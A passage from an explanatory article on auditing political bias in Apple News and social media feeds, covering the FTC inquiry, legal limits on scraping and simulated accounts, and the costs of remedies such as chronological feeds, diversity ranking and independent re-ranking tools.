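The free speech objection is more serious. If readers' unstated expectations were enough to justify a case, the government could pursue any newspaper whose readers expected balance. Officials would also have to decide which articles favour which side, and *Moody* leaves such decisions to editors. A warning can also influence editors before any court has tested the theory, and two days after the letter, the group's morning counts included their first right-leaning outlet since November. According to Techdirt, a site critical of the FTC, a federal court held in 2026 that the agency's investigation of a transgender health non-profit violated the First Amendment. That case did not concern news apps, but it suggests judges will scrutinise FTC inquiries that touch on speech.

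A narrow version of Ferguson's theory is reasonable. If Apple promised to ignore politics and secretly excluded conservative outlets, that would be ordinary deception. But Apple could comply by changing the promise, without changing which outlets it selects.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, followed up on February 19 by asking Apple for its internal data on the political spread of featured stories, the results of any internal audits, and the appeals process for publishers who think the app has treated them unfairly (Blackburn, 2026). The internal data would be more useful to an auditor than another count of outlets, especially if it included the stories that editors considered and rejected.

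On November 30, Media Research Center president David Bozell sent Ferguson a four-page letter urging him to investigate further. Cornelio (2026) reported this on the group's own site in *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News*. AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) responded that the group's method caused the imbalance it complained about.

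### Limits on scraping and simulated accounts

American auditors have no general right to platform data, so they usually collect it themselves, often against the companies' terms. X bans scraping without its written consent. Facebook tells people to use one account under their everyday name, which rules out simulated users, however little data they collect.

Breaking a website's terms of service is not necessarily a crime. Christian Sandvig, whose paper on auditing algorithms proposed many of these methods, joined other researchers in suing the US government in 2016 over the federal computer crime law. They feared prosecution for creating fake accounts to test websites for discrimination. In 2020, a federal judge ruled that breaking a site's terms in this way would not violate that law.

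Companies can still sue auditors for breach of contract or close their accounts, even when the auditors collect data through real users. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads through volunteers' browsers. Technical barriers can stop an audit just as effectively, as when TikTok's stronger bot detection ended Ibrahim's data collection.

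| Method | Usual obstacle | Position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping public pages | Bans on automated collection | Large services cannot ban eligible researchers by contract |
| Simulated accounts | Bans on automation and false identities | Unclear, since each post is public but one account's feed may not be |
| Recordings by volunteers | Bans on collecting data through users' accounts | Volunteers can consent to share their data, but the company may still object |
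| Official research interfaces | Quotas, gaps and company supervision | A right to public data that researchers can enforce in court |

X has now promised that its terms will no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape, but Bekavac and Palmieri note that the terms will not expressly permit it either, and X could still block scraping software. Yet nobody could have discovered how much the official databases leave out without collecting data independently.

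### Remedies and their costs

Each possible remedy enforces a different standard, and a different group of people sets it.

| Remedy | Standard | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company's own description of its ranking | The company |
| Chronological option | Accounts the user follows, in proportion to how often they post | Users and the accounts they follow |
| Ranking for diversity of viewpoint | A chosen mix of opposing views | Whoever scores the articles and picks the mix |
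| Re-ranking by an independent tool | Any standard built into the tool | Its designers and the users who install it |

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to defend in an American court, but a company can disclose a skew without correcting it. Figures on what the ranking produced, such as each party's share of the posts shown, are more useful than a description of the ranking, though they would depend on the company's choice of lean scores.

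A chronological option reduces the time people spend on the platform and can show them more untrustworthy content, as Guess and colleagues found on Facebook and Instagram. It affects only the people who choose it, and about 24% of the participants in Gauthier's experiment were already using X's chronological feed before it began. It would work poorly for a search engine because the newest page is rarely the most useful.

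Ranking for diversity requires deciding which views are missing. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes software that estimates a user's leanings from what they have read, compares them with those of nine typical kinds of American voter, and finds other users whose positions are far from that user's. It then recommends articles those other users read. In a simulation, its recommendations were more varied than those of standard methods.

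The simulation used 40,000 articles from 41 outlets, each labeled with its outlet's AllSides rating. AllSides would therefore set the standard of balance, and the software could recommend a neutral report from Fox News as a conservative view. The articles were also spread evenly over five positions from very liberal to very conservative, unlike real news.

In one of the paper's examples, a liberal user has a 94% chance of reading a very liberal article about abortion and a 10% chance of reading a very conservative one. Ten liberal articles would get about 9.4 reads, while five of each would get 5.2, a drop of 45%. A company that earns money from attention has little reason to accept that drop, and under *Moody* an American government probably could not force it to. Earl and colleagues also cite research in which some people became more polarised after seeing opposing views.

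With independent tools, researchers don't need the company's consent. For their re-ranking experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues paid participants $20 to install a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed. A language model flagged hostile or antidemocratic posts, such as those supporting political violence, and the extension moved them down for some participants and up for others. Participants knew that their feed would change, but not in which direction.

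After ten days, participants' feelings towards the other party had warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale if hostile posts were moved down their feeds, and cooled by about as much if the posts were moved up. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that such feelings usually take about three years to change this much in the United States, and that Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. People who saw less hostility spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

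This standard is civility rather than balance between left and right, and applying it could favor one side. Suppose a feed has 100 political posts from each side, and 20 of one side's posts and 30 of the other's are hostile. Moving the hostile posts to the bottom leaves 80 and 70 above them, so the more civil side gets 53% of the upper part of the feed. The language model could add to the difference if it wrongly flagged one side's posts as hostile more often than the other's.

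A user who installs such a tool chooses the standard without a government order, so *Moody* is no obstacle. But browser extensions rarely work inside phone apps, and X can disable one by changing the code of its pages.
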